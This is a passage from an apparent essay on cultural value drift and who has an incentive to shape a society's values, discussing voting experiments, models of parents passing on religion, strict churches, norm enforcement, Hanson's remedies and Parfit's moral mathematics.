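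Moses Shayo and Alon Harel tested much lower chances of casting the deciding vote, closer to those in a real election. As Tyran and Wagner describe it, groups of six voted on how to share $50 among four of their members, while the other two had nothing at stake. Of the members with money at stake, 29 per cent voted for equal shares when they had a 24 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, and 40 per cent did so when they had one chance in 10,000. That difference could well be due to luck. Of the members with nothing at stake, 75 to 100 per cent voted for equal shares.

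The gap between 40 per cent and 75 per cent is hard to reconcile with the theory. When a vote has one chance in 10,000 of deciding the outcome, voting to give up $10 has an expected cost of a tenth of a cent. If people weighed costs as the theory assumes, those with money at stake should have voted almost exactly like those without. Perhaps they voted in their own interest out of habit, or thought it fair to do so.

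These experiments measure how people act on the values they already have, and don't follow anyone long enough to see those values change. But votes and opinions are much of what other people copy, so they can still affect how a society's values change, even when expressing them takes little sacrifice. This may lead a society to praise values that few of its members would give something up to live by.

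People with little influence therefore give up little by either neglecting the common good or speaking up for it. Which they do depends on what they enjoy, what they admire and what their friends approve of, none of which the theory explains. If people follow the crowd, as Tyran's voters seem to have done, values may drift toward whichever ones people happen to think are becoming popular.

People don't always express generous views, even when doing so requires no sacrifice. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57 per cent said that their government spent too much on foreign aid and only 6 per cent said that it spent too little. In *Moral Values and Voting*, Enke finds that Americans' values became more communal over about a decade, meaning that people put more weight on loyalty to their own group relative to concern for everyone alike. The change was largest in rural areas.

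### What explains the spread of liberal values

Over several centuries, though, values in many countries have moved in a liberal direction. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that moral insight best explains this shift. He defines liberalism as treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing needless violence and coercion. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, sets out Huemer's argument and tries to answer it.

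Huemer observes that societies around the world have become more liberal about slavery, torture, war, democracy and the position of women. Genetic evolution is too slow to account for this. If each change had a separate cultural explanation, it would be a coincidence that they all went in the same direction. Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, would explain the pattern if people have gradually been discovering those truths.

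Cofnas replies that self-interest and empathy would produce the same pattern. Most people dislike being bullied and so gain from norms against it, and majorities tend to establish such norms when they have the power. He thinks early foragers did this when they banded together against domineering men. Farming later brought large armies and rulers who were harder to resist, so modern liberalism is partly a return to older norms. Hanson also sees some recent drift as a return to forager habits. The evidence about early foragers comes mostly from groups that anthropologists studied in the twentieth century, which may differ from those of the distant past.

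Cofnas's best evidence is that people who demanded rights for themselves often failed to extend them to others. The American colonists declared that all men were created equal but kept their slaves. The men of the French Revolution proclaimed the rights of man and then banned women's political clubs. Cofnas asks why, if they had discovered a truth about equality, they applied it only to themselves. A realist could answer that self-interest keeps people from seeing truths that would disadvantage them. People would then also recognise their own rights before other people's, so the historical order doesn't settle whether they had discovered a truth.

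Cofnas accepts that self-interest can't explain every change in values. Concern for animal welfare, for example, has grown even though animals can't campaign for it. He attributes changes like this to empathy. He thinks empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors look after their relatives and cooperate with others, and that it therefore gives us no reason to believe in moral truths.

Huemer and Cofnas also disagree about whether changing attitudes helped reduce violence or resulted from its decline. Huemer notes that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, and attributes part of the fall to changing attitudes. Cofnas thinks that wealth and better policing made life safer, and that people who rarely saw violence then found it more shocking. Both could be partly right, since a society that disapproves of violence is more likely to pay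 for police.

Low influence is compatible with either explanation. A voter who won't decide the result loses little by following her conscience. If her conscience detects moral truths, as Huemer believes, large electorates should help those truths spread. If it consists of empathy and her friends' opinions, large electorates will spread those instead.

Cofnas's explanation faces the difficulty that Olson described. A peasant gains from a successful revolt whether or not he joins it, so self-interest should have kept most peasants at home. But a person could sometimes gain from liberal values without waiting for everyone else. Cofnas gives the example of Elizabeth Freeman, a slave in Massachusetts who in 1780 heard a public reading of the state's new constitution, including the line that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom on that basis and won. The state's strong abolitionist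 movement probably helped her, but she had enough to gain from the verdict that she didn't need to expect her case to change what anyone else thought about slavery.

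## Who does have an incentive to shape values

Elizabeth Freeman had a reason to act because one verdict could free her, whatever the rest of Massachusetts thought. Parents are often in a similar position. A mother has almost no effect on her country's religious beliefs, but she has a good deal of effect on her son's, and she may care more about his beliefs than about anything the country does.

### Parents

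*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models how much effort parents would put into passing on their values to their children. In the simplest version, everyone holds one of two values, A or B. A might be the belief that people should keep the Sabbath, and B the belief that they needn't. Each parent has one child and wants that child to have a good life, but judges the child's life by the parent's own values. Bisin and Verdier call this "imperfect empathy". For example, a mother who keeps the Sabbath may feel sorry for her son if he works on it, even if she knows he would enjoy the work and spending the money.

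She is therefore willing to give something up to pass her value on. Her effort works with probability d, and a higher d takes more of her time and money. If it doesn't work, the child copies an adult picked at random from the whole society. Let q be the share of adults who hold A. An A parent's child then ends up with A with probability

d<sub>A</sub> + (1 − d<sub>A</sub>)q

and a B parent's child does so with probability (1 − d<sub>B</sub>)q. Averaging over all the parents gives A's share of the next generation:

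q′ = q + q(1 − q)(d<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>)

So A spreads if A parents try harder than B parents.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 parents hold A, so q is 0.2, and that d<sub>A</sub> is 0.4 and d<sub>B</sub> is 0.1. The A parents pass A directly to 80 of their children. The other 120 children copy someone at random, and a fifth of them, or 24, copy an A. The B parents pass B directly to 80 of their 800 children, and a fifth of the remaining 720, or 144, copy an A. Altogether, 248 children hold A, so its share rises from 20 to 24.8 per cent.

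The A parents try harder because they are in a minority. If parents do nothing, a B parent's child still has an 80 per cent chance of holding B, but an A parent's child has only a 20 per cent chance of holding A. Suppose ΔV is how much better a parent thinks it is to have a child who shares her value, and an effort of d lowers her utility by ½d². Her best effort is then ΔV multiplied by the share of people who disagree with her. If both groups care equally, with ΔV at 0.5, A parents choose 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and B parents choose 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, as in the example.

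As A spreads, A parents relax and B parents start to worry. A's share passes 40 per cent after five generations and then slowly approaches a half, where both groups make the same effort. If A parents minded twice as much as B parents, A's share would settle at two-thirds. Using a later version with more than two groups, Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2009) conclude in *Cultural transmission, socialization and the population dynamics of multiple-trait distributions* that the groups that last are those most intolerant of other people's traits. "Intolerant" here means only that parents strongly want their children to be like them. This is not reassuring, since a bad value can survive in a society simply because its holders hate to see their children give it up.

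These results depend on how parents judge their children and on whether they can offset the influence of a society with different values. In a companion article, Bisin and Verdier (2001) show that if parents judged a child's life by the child's own values, everyone would eventually have the same preferences. They also consider a version called "It takes a village to raise a child", in which a child adopts her parent's value only if another adult reinforces it. A parent with few like-minded neighbours then has little influence however hard she tries, so she tries less. If both groups are equally devoted, the one that starts smaller gradually dies out.

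### Why devoted parents can ignore the trajectory

Suppose that a child who shares her faith is worth £50,000 to an A mother. Her effort raises the chance of that from 20 to 52 per cent, which is worth £16,000 to her. It also adds, on average, about a third of a believer to the next generation. If her society has 100 million people and its better trajectory would be worth £100,000 to her, that addition is worth about a thirtieth of a penny to her. She can therefore work very hard on her child's values without having any reason to work on her society's. Bisin and Verdier's model, like Nunn's, assumes infinitely many people, so she has no influence on society in it, which is approximately true in a large country.

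A mother does have a stake in how her society's values change, since her child may well copy a stranger. She can also partly protect the child, so the third step of the argument, that the drift reaches her whatever she does, fails in her case. In one version of the model, parents choose how many of the people around the child share their value, for instance by moving house or paying for a religious school. If a mother's own effort is 0.8 and half of those people agree with her, she succeeds directly with probability 0.4. So she has good reason to find out what the local teachers and teenagers believe. But if she doesn't like what she finds, moving will usually do more for her than campaigning.

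Bisin and Verdier assume that parents don't think about later descendants, but caring about them would not change much. If the A mother succeeds with her child, each grandchild has a 52 per cent chance of holding A, compared with 18 per cent if she fails. With the same shares and efforts in every generation, this difference of 34 percentage points falls to about 12 for a great-grandchild and 4 for the generation after that. Someone who wants her family to be devout in 150 years should worry about society, because it will have determined most of what they believe by then, but she can't change it.

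Parents' efforts also work against one another. Bisin and Verdier point out that if A parents cut their effort to 0.3 and B parents stopped trying, A's share would still rise to 24.8 per cent with less effort from everyone, so they call the parents' efforts inefficient. But I think this leaves out what the parents want. Only 44 per cent of the A parents' children would hold A, instead of 52 per cent, and slightly fewer of the B parents' children would hold B. With the numbers used here, this would matter more to parents in both groups than the effort saved. An agreement to cut effort in this way would suit people who cared only about the mix of values in society, but these parents care about their own children's values and not about the mix.

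### Religion in American families

*Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States* (Bisin, Topa and Verdier, 2004) tested a version of the model on General Social Survey data from 1972 to 1996. It treated the choice of a spouse as part of the effort to pass on a faith, because two parents who share a faith are much better at passing it on. When both parents were Protestant, 92 per cent of the children were too. When one was Protestant and the other Catholic, 51 per cent of the children were Protestant and 31 per cent Catholic.

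People who want children of their own faith can therefore be expected to look hard for a spouse who shares it, especially if there are few to choose from. *Beyond the Melting Pot* (Bisin and Verdier, 2000) predicted this, and the survey supports the prediction. Catholics were 4 per cent of the people sampled in Tennessee, but 66 per cent of them had married other Catholics. In Illinois, Jews were less than 2 per cent of the sample, and 91 per cent of them had married other Jews.

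People may also marry within their faith because they meet at church or because their parents insist. Bisin and colleagues therefore compared their model with others in which parents made no deliberate effort to shape their children's religion, and theirs fitted the data much better. However, it fitted the data on marriages better than the data on children's religion. They also had no direct measure of how hard it is to raise a child in each faith, and assumed that it was equally hard in all of them. They estimated that Jews minded having a Catholic child far more than Catholics minded having a Jewish one, but some of that difference might be because it is harder to raise a child in one faith than in the other.

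In the estimates, minorities try harder than majorities, but the smallest ones may find it too difficult. A family with hardly any fellow believers nearby struggles to find a school or a suitable husband, so a very small group's effort at first rises as the group grows. Effort falls only when the group is on its way to becoming a majority.

At the time, people were predicting that rising intermarriage would make American Jews vanish. Bisin and colleagues argued that such forecasts ignored the extra effort a shrinking group makes to preserve itself, and recalled that sociologists in the 1960s had wrongly expected Orthodox Jews to assimilate. More recent figures only partly support this argument. The Pew Research Center found in 2020 that 61 per cent of Jews who had married since 2010 had a non-Jewish spouse, though almost no Orthodox Jews did.

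Other later tests are also mixed. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, Bisin and Verdier call the evidence that ethnic and religious traits survive across generations "pervasive". In 2016 they and two colleagues reported that members of ethnic minorities in Britain had stronger ethnic identities in mixed neighbourhoods than in segregated ones, as one would expect if people try harder when outnumbered. But Francesco Giavazzi and colleagues (2019), who followed the descendants of immigrants to the United States as far as the fourth generation, found that persistence depends on the value. Deep religious beliefs and some family values moved towards those of other Americans very slowly, while attitudes to cooperation, redistribution and sex before marriage moved quite fast.

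Parents may also have less lasting influence than they think. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009) compared identical and non-identical twins and found that upbringing did much to explain teenagers' political attitudes, but its effect mostly disappeared once they left home. Parents who know this have less reason to try to shape their children's values.

In the early 1970s, about 5 per cent of Americans told the General Social Survey that they had no religion. By the early 2020s, more than a quarter did. Bisin and colleagues had already noticed that children who didn't get their religion from their parents were especially likely to end up with no religion or in a smaller faith. Religious affiliation fell even though most parents were presumably trying to pass on their beliefs.

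### Finding out what works for oneself

People without children may also have a selfish reason to examine the customs they grew up with. In *History as Evolution*, Nunn (2020) calculates how many people would do so in a version of his model in which everyone else copies the previous generation. Suppose that the right one of two practices adds 10 to a person's payoff, the wrong one subtracts 10, and finding out which is right subtracts 4. Suppose also that each generation has a 10 per cent chance of a shock, after which either practice is equally likely to be right. Five-sixths of people will then follow tradition. If more did, too many would be copying each other's outdated habits, and some of them would do better by investigating.

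People who investigate customs do it for themselves, but the next generation copies them, so they keep their society's customs up to date without meaning to. This works for customs that a person can try out alone, such as when to marry or whether to save, but less well for those that nobody can, such as lavish weddings.

### Groups that can reward their members

Large groups do sometimes organise, even though by Olson's formula an ordinary member gains almost nothing from contributing to the common good. Olson explained this by selective incentives, which are rewards for contributors only or penalties for non-contributors only. For example, the American Medical Association lobbied on behalf of all doctors, but only members got its help with malpractice suits. Olson saw the lobbying as a by-product of selling such services.

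A church could pay for the spread of its values in the same way. Suppose it runs a nursery that costs $4,000 a year per child, charges its members $4,500, and spends the other $500 on missionaries. Parents might join for the nursery and not care about the missionaries. But a competitor could open a nursery next door and charge $4,000. The church would then keep these families only if it offered them something they can't buy, such as close friends, help in a crisis, or potential spouses for their children.

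Members have to supply most of these things themselves, so a congregation has a free-rider problem of its own. The economist Laurence Iannaccone used this to explain why people join churches that forbid drinking and dancing or require peculiar clothes. In *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994), he argued that such rules drive away half-hearted members and leave the others with fewer things to do outside the church.

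Suppose half the members of a congregation give it ten hours a week and the other half give nothing, and each member gets £10 of benefit a week for every hour the average member gives. The average is five hours, so everyone gets £50. Now the church requires plain dress. Committed members spend most of their time together, so they mind this only as much as losing £20 a week. The others have to wear it among outsiders and mind it as much as losing £110. They leave, because belonging could never give them more than £100. The average rises to ten hours, and the committed members get £100, or £80 after allowing for the clothes, so they are better off with the rule even though they dislike the clothes too.

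Iannaccone showed that members of strict American denominations attend more often and give more of their income, but it is less clear that strictness wins converts. Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde (2001) studied Americans born between 1903 and 1973 and attributed about three-quarters of the shift from mainline to conservative Protestantism to conservative women having more children. A church can also be too strict, since each new rule drives away some people who would have worked hard for the church.

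Hanson thinks the groups that keep their values for generations are those that limit contact with outsiders. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview by Ivan, he gives the example of the Amish, who use horses and buggies instead of cars so that they won't travel far and meet other people. He has known many eccentric groups whose members' children went to college and became eccentric in other ways. He would like society to indulge new cults, and perhaps subsidise them, because so few become lasting cultures.

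Someone in a group like this has a real incentive to watch how its values change. If it has 200 members, she may be able to influence them, and she would lose a great deal if the group broke up. But this doesn't give her an incentive to care about the values of the wider society. An Amish elder has no more reason than anyone else to worry about what Americans in general will believe in a hundred years, and he has already arranged his family's life so that those beliefs will affect it less.

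### Punishing people who fail to punish

Rules need someone to enforce them, and people are tempted to leave that to others too. The political scientist Robert Axelrod described a computer simulation of this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Twenty players had repeated chances to cheat. Cheating gained a player 3 points and took 1 point from each of the others. Anyone who noticed could punish the cheat, giving up 2 points to take 9 away. Players differed in boldness (how great a risk of being seen they would take) and vengefulness (how likely they were to punish). High scorers had more offspring, who inherited their traits with occasional mutations.

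Punishing a cheat didn't undo the damage, and the punisher lost another 2 points. Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. In two runs, the players ended up very bold and hardly ever punished anyone. In another two they were neither bold nor vengeful, and only one run produced anything like a norm against cheating. He then let players also punish anyone who saw cheating and did nothing, with the same point losses. Being vengeful was now an advantage, and cheating became rare in all five runs.

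Axelrod assumed that people who punish cheats are equally ready to punish those who let cheats off, which may not be true. When José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt his simulation in 2005, they could get the opposite result by running it for longer or slightly changing its parameters. The simulation therefore shows that this kind of enforcement can sustain a norm, but not that it usually will.

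The Quakers had a rule much like Axelrod's. They disowned members who married outsiders and disciplined members who went to the weddings. This probably helped keep their values distinct, but it also lost them many young people, and British Quakers gave it up around 1860.

The norm in the simulation doesn't have to be a good one, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson pointed out in their 1992 article *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. If people punish anyone who fails to shun a divorced neighbour, each of them has a selfish reason to shun her, even if they all think it cruel. Enforcement like this gives people an incentive to uphold the values their group already has, but not to ask whether those values are worth upholding, and asking may itself get them punished.

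### Activists and others who profit from change

The earlier estimate, that a one in 1,000 chance of reforming society is worth only £100 to someone who would gain £100,000 from the reform, left out fame. If she would value being remembered as a great reformer at £5 million, the same chance is worth another £5,000. She may also get followers, invitations and a salary long before anyone knows if the campaign will succeed. These are selective incentives, because people who don't campaign don't get them, and they help explain why there are so many activists.

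Hanson complains that such rewards favour change whether or not it is good. We admire people who altered our norms, but seldom know the names of those who talked their neighbours out of something foolish. According to *Our Slapdash Cultural Change*, the people who start these changes are mostly writers, academics and artists, often between their late twenties and their forties, who can risk their reputations. By the time the results of a new norm are clear, it has spread too far to withdraw, and nobody is responsible for learning from the mistake. Unlike a company that sells a dangerous car and may have to recall it, a writer who made a harmful idea fashionable usually keeps the money earned from it.

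I think the complaint is partly right, but people have also become famous for stopping change. Phyllis Schlafly made her name in the 1970s by campaigning against the Equal Rights Amendment to the American constitution, and the amendment failed. The rewards seem to come from conspicuous success in a fight, on either side. Hanson is right, though, that they come too early to depend on the long-term results.

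Some evidence suggests that activists, like other people, do more of whatever brings them attention. William Brady and colleagues (2021) studied over 7,000 Twitter users and found that those who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage tended to express more of it afterwards. The study covered only what people said in public over a fairly short time, so it doesn't show that their values changed.

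A company can have a much larger incentive if it would get most of the benefit from a new custom. De Beers, which controlled most of the world's supply of diamonds, began advertising diamond engagement rings in Japan in the 1960s. The journalist Edward Jay Epstein reported that about 5 per cent of engaged Japanese women received one in 1967 and about 60 per cent in 1981. The Japanese were also getting much richer, so advertising may not explain the whole increase. De Beers didn't face the problem Olson described, because almost every extra ring contained one of its diamonds. It had no reason to care whether couples would have been happier spending the money on something else.

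Rulers may also gain from changing what people value. Hanson tells Ivan that nineteenth-century governments turned peasants into Frenchmen, often against their wishes, by imposing one language and one market on separate local cultures. This was one of the larger deliberate changes of values in history, and governments made it because a unified country could pay for a bigger army. Each government got the taxes and the soldiers, so it had an incentive that no peasant had, but the incentive was to make people useful to the state.

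Someone who wants to influence values long after their death could set up a foundation. An endowment of £1 million growing at 5 per cent a year above inflation would become about £17 billion in two centuries. Hanson complains that the law has prevented foundations from simply reinvesting their money, to keep the dead from having too much power. If he is right, the law has removed one of the few institutions with a reason to take a very long view. But a foundation has to employ living people, whose values also drift. In 1976 Henry Ford II resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation, which his family had endowed, complaining that it showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had funded it.

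### Whole societies

A society that could manage its own values might still have to give them up to compete with others, as Assadi thinks happened when farmers displaced hunter-gatherers. He describes three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many independent states, and a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

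A world government could forbid practices that help a society compete but that people would regret in the long run. Existing international bodies can't do this, because they have no power to compel. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds its help from those it believes are trying to build weapons. Assadi thinks a stronger body might grow out of institutions like these, or one country might conquer the rest.

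Coordination can work without government. In the 1970s, the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey agreed on a list of fishing spots and drew lots. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, so everybody got a turn at the best places. The fishermen policed this themselves, which was easy because a man arriving at a good spot on his day would notice at once if somebody else was in it. Assadi's international example is the agreement to limit CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

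Both examples are easier cases for international agreement than values are. An American government study had estimated that the United States would gain from cutting its own use of CFCs even if no other country did, so it had its own reason to act. Few companies made CFCs, and governments agreed about what the harm was. Countries trying to preserve a way of life by agreement would have to choose which one to preserve, and then notice if any of them was quietly abandoning it.

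A society with a strong enough defensive advantage can ignore its competitors, so it needs no agreement. Assadi suggests that some Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean remained hunter-gatherers because farmers had no ships that could reach them. A group in some remote part of space might one day be as safe, but its members could still change one another's minds. All three conditions protect a society from outside competition, but none stops drift inside it, such as that caused by generational replacement or the small decisions of Sunday shoppers.

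Assadi uses the conditions to set a minimum for the chance that competition will decide the future, assuming that humanity survives. Suppose someone thinks that a world government is 30 per cent likely, that strong coordination is 40 per cent likely if there is no world government, and that a strong defensive advantage is 20 per cent likely if there is neither. The chance that none of the three exists is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent. The true chance could be higher, because a world government might fail to prevent competition. Assadi doesn't offer figures of his own, but wants to show that a person would have to be very confident about at least one of the conditions to dismiss the danger.

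Hardly anyone has an incentive to bring these conditions about. A world government that preserved good values would be a public good, benefiting even the countries that had refused to help set it up. A country that wanted to rule the world would have a stronger incentive to create one, but would then presumably choose which values to preserve. Assadi admits that if competition has decided most of history, we should doubt that our efforts to stop it would succeed.

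A world government might also make a mistake permanent. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns that the rulers of a global dictatorship would have no outside world to show them that a better way of life was possible. Their state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might help it last. Assadi adds that advanced AI systems, which need not age or die, could be made to keep a fixed set of values indefinitely. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to do this, they would probably have preserved slavery, and most of them would have thought they were protecting civilisation. This seems to me a strong reason to want any such institution to be weak or easy to reverse, though that would make it worse at stopping drift.

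### Hanson's remedies

In 2026 Hanson wrote that his ideas for fixing cultural drift were converging on steering culture deliberately. He set aside the alternatives of letting civilisation collapse or splitting it into many isolated societies because he thought them terrible or impossible. Steering culture requires people to learn how to manage it, to adopt more competent governments, and to value adaptation, which he thinks modern culture is losing.

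He would start with firms because they have a selfish reason to learn how to keep a culture from decaying. Decay now destroys much of the value of companies, he says, so anyone who discovered how to prevent it could make a lot of money. Societies could then borrow the method, which avoids the free-rider problem for a while. But managers can choose whom to hire and dismiss people who don't fit in, while a decent government can't choose its citizens or expel them for not fitting in.

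To make government more competent, Hanson favours futarchy, a system he invented in which voters choose a goal and betting markets choose the policies. The government adopts a policy if traders expect the goal to be better met with it than without it. Traders who are right make money, so unlike ordinary voters, they have an incentive to study the consequences of policies. Hanson also suggests betting markets on how well particular small groups will do in future, and would reward or dismiss the leaders of those groups according to the price.

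A market like this gives people a reason to think about the trajectory, but it needs a measurable result. Traders could bet on a country's population in 2100, but would find it much harder to bet on whether its people will be honest or kind. A government that followed the market might sacrifice honesty and kindness for a higher population. The payoff is also a long way off, so most traders would be betting on what later traders will think.

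He thinks another possibility is to let businesses run more of life, including governments. He tells Ivan that firms would try new ways of raising children that ordinary parents avoid for fear of disapproval, and mentions profit-making orphanages that could sell the children at eighteen. He acknowledges that this would be slavery and that most people hate the idea, but thinks it belongs on the list. Ivan answers that he finds capitalism more frightening than government. Profit would give firms an incentive to shape values, but we would still have to decide which values we wanted them to shape, and they would have no reason to ask us.

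Hanson considers it hardest to get people to value adaptation. If a government set out to prevent cultural drift, he tells Ivan, it would ask people for sacrifices, and they would refuse and resent being steered. He therefore proposes giving the government a different goal that people might regard as sacred, such as having a million people live in space as soon as possible, or ending death from ageing. A declining civilisation couldn't achieve either, so the government would have to prevent the decline. People would also be ashamed to abandon the goal when it became expensive.

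The scheme requires voters to support one thing for the sake of another that they don't much care about. It might work for a time, but the sense that a goal is sacred is itself a value, and may drift like the others. A generation that no longer saw the point of living in space would have little reason to keep paying for it. Someone would also have to persuade the public to adopt the goal, and the only likely candidates are the activists whose judgement Hanson distrusts.

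## Whether an unselfish person has reason to act

The argument is about people who count only their own gains and losses, and few people are that selfish. Suppose a woman cares about everybody's welfare as much as her own. Her influence on her society's values is just as small, but she also has to count its effect on 100 million other people.

### Small chances

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people who dismiss such effects make mistakes in "moral mathematics", such as treating a very small chance as no chance at all.

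Parfit's example is an American presidential election, at a time when the country had 200 million people. He puts the chance that one vote in a large marginal state decides the result at about one in 100 million. If electing the better candidate would benefit the average American by $100, the total benefit is $20 billion, and a one in 100 million chance of it is worth $200. To the person who casts it, the vote is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent. Parfit accepts that nobody could justify voting by the benefit to themselves.

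Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan (2007) showed in *Voting as a Rational Choice* that an unselfish person's reason to vote doesn't depend on the size of the electorate. If the number of voters doubles, the chance of deciding a close election roughly halves, but about twice as many people benefit from the result, so the two changes cancel out.

Suppose a city of a million voters holds a referendum in which a tie counts as a "no". Based on the polls, the "yes" vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent. One of the roughly 100,000 possible totals in that range is a tie, so an extra "yes" has one chance in 100,000 of deciding the result. If a "yes" result is worth $50 to each voter, the extra vote has an expected value of $500 to the city. In a country of 100 million voters with the same polls, the chance is one in ten million, but a "yes" result is worth $5 billion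 in total, so the expected value of the vote is still $500. The voter's own expected gain is a twentieth of a cent in the city and a two-thousandth of a cent in the country.

She doesn't have to be completely unselfish to vote for this reason. If she cares about each stranger a hundredth as much as about herself, the vote is still worth about $5 to her. But it is worth that much only if the result is in doubt. If the polls put "yes" at 70 per cent, give or take two points, a tie is practically impossible, and an unselfish person should stay at home.

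In *The Paradox of Voting*, Steelman rejects the idea that voting is a moral duty. He argues that one vote almost certainly won't affect anybody's well-being, and that someone who wants to do good could spend the hour volunteering. Parfit would say that the first point ignores how much is at stake. If there were many nuclear reactors with many parts, and engineers ignored every one-in-a-million risk, there would soon be a catastrophe. Steelman's second point is stronger, because an unselfish person should compare voting with the best other use of her time.

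Under some theories of rational choice, people should ignore sufficiently small chances. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that this solves many difficult problems. For instance, a person who must never kill the innocent could hardly drive a car if she had to count every remote risk of killing someone. But the policy works badly when many people follow it. If one of 100 million voters will decide an election and each ignores her own chance of being that voter, together they ignore something that is certain to happen.

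### Small effects

A benefit that nobody could notice may not count as a benefit, which makes it a harder case than a small chance. Parfit tests this with an example adapted from Jonathan Glover. A thousand wounded men are lying in the desert, in agony from thirst, and a thousand other people each have a pint of water. They can pour their water into a cart to be divided equally among the men, so each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint. Once each man has a tenth of a pint, he can't notice another thousandth. If unnoticeable benefits don't count, nobody has a reason to add water after the first hundred pints, and the other 900 go to waste.

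Parfit thinks this is obviously wrong. If a man's pain can't become less bad unless he notices, then it is at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, and so on up to 1,000. It follows that a whole pint relieves his thirst no better than a tenth of one. Parfit rejects that result and concludes that a man's thirst can become slightly less bad without his being able to tell. One could instead deny that the steps add up in this way, but would then have to admit that acts which each do nothing can together do a great deal.

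Parfit makes the same point about harm. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse. The victims end up in severe pain, and Parfit thinks each torturer acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim by himself.

Parfit offers two explanations of why these tiny effects matter. One is based on the sum of a single person's effects on everyone, and the other on what the group does together. He prefers to rely on the second because fewer people dispute it. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with his conclusion but calls his main arguments for it "highly questionable", including the claim about unnoticed pain and the argument that adds up a single person's effects.

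The choice between these explanations matters in practice for value drift. Parfit's principle about groups applies only to someone who believes that enough other people will act too. A woman who expects to resist a drift alone can't appeal to it, so her reason to act depends on the total effect of her own actions. The principle also gives no one a reason to join a group that is already large enough. If four people standing on a platform are enough to save a hundred trapped miners, a fifth who knows this should do something else.

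Sunday shopping is an easier case for her. Shopping on Sunday is worth $50 to each shopper but costs each of the town's 10,000 people two cents, or $200 altogether, so an unselfish person would shop on Saturday. Parfit thinks people overlook harm like this because ordinary morality suits small communities, where anyone who does a lot of damage leaves somebody with a serious complaint. In a large society, a person can do just as much damage without giving anyone a reason to complain.

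### How long the effect lasts, and in which direction

An unselfish person will also see the $5,000 drift differently, because her $20 contribution saved her only 0.005 cents but was worth $5,000 to everyone together. However, influencing values differs from giving water to thirsty men, because the effect may outlast the people alive now and it is harder to know whether that effect is good.

Suppose that half the effect survives into each new generation, and that every generation is the same size. The contribution then saves $5,000 in this generation, $2,500 in the next, $1,250 in the one after, and so on, which adds up to $10,000. More generally, if a share r survives each time, the total is

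$5,000 / (1 − r)

so if nine-tenths survives, the contribution is worth $50,000.

Now suppose she isn't sure that the drift is bad. If she is wrong, resisting it does as much harm as it would have done good. If p is her chance of being right and half the effect survives each generation, her contribution is worth

p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $10,000 = (2p − 1) × $10,000

If she is 50.1 per cent sure, this comes to $20, which is exactly what she pays.

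| How sure she is of the direction | Effect lasts one generation | Half survives each generation | Nine-tenths survives each generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | $10 | $20 | $100 |
| 51% | $100 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 60% | $1,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 75% | $2,500 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 100% | $5,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |

The size of the society makes no difference to these figures. Among a billion people, the same contribution would avert a tenth as much of the drift for ten times as many people. The value of her contribution depends on how long its effect lasts and whether it pushes values in the right direction.

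An effect may not last a generation. Spread over fifty years, the $5,000 loss is $100 a year, so a contribution whose effect wore off after a month would save everyone together about $8. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) found that television advertisements in a Texas election shifted voters' preferences considerably, but that the effect soon faded. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) found that ten-minute doorstep conversations in Miami had a more lasting effect, reducing prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. We can't infer much from either result about which effects last thirty years.

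A longer-lasting effect also makes a mistake worse, so if she is only 49 per cent likely to be right, it increases the expected harm. She will probably also be less sure what would be good for distant generations. Suppose she is 75 per cent sure what would be good for people now alive but has no idea about their descendants. Her contribution is then worth $2,500, however long its effect lasts.

She also has other uses for her $20. If a hospital could do $500 of good with it, and half the effect on values survives each generation, she should give to the hospital unless she is more than 52.5 per cent sure that she would be pushing values in the right direction.

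Doubt does give her a strong reason to learn about value drift. If some reading raised her confidence from 50.1 to 60 per cent, the value of her contribution would rise from $20 to $2,000. Rational ignorance therefore applies only to a selfish person, who ignores the benefits to other people.

However, unselfish people on the other side can do the same calculation. A man who is 60 per cent sure the drift is good will think $20 spent on speeding it up is worth $2,000. If he and the woman both contribute, their contributions cancel out and they have wasted $40. The disagreement should also make each of them less confident if the other is equally well informed and well-meaning.

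History is not a very good guide to the right direction either. Societies have become more liberal over the last few centuries, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in future will aim at what is good, suggests explanations that would not lead us to expect values to keep improving. This change may have been one big wave that could have gone differently, for instance if China had industrialised first. Liberal values may suit industrial economies, or countries may have conformed to one another for the sake of trade and peace.

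The essay also points out that progress may look like decline by another standard. Total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, may regret that families have become much smaller. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. An unselfish person who helped change her society's values in 1900 might have contributed to smaller families or factory farming without intending to.

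### Buffers, and helping without making a difference

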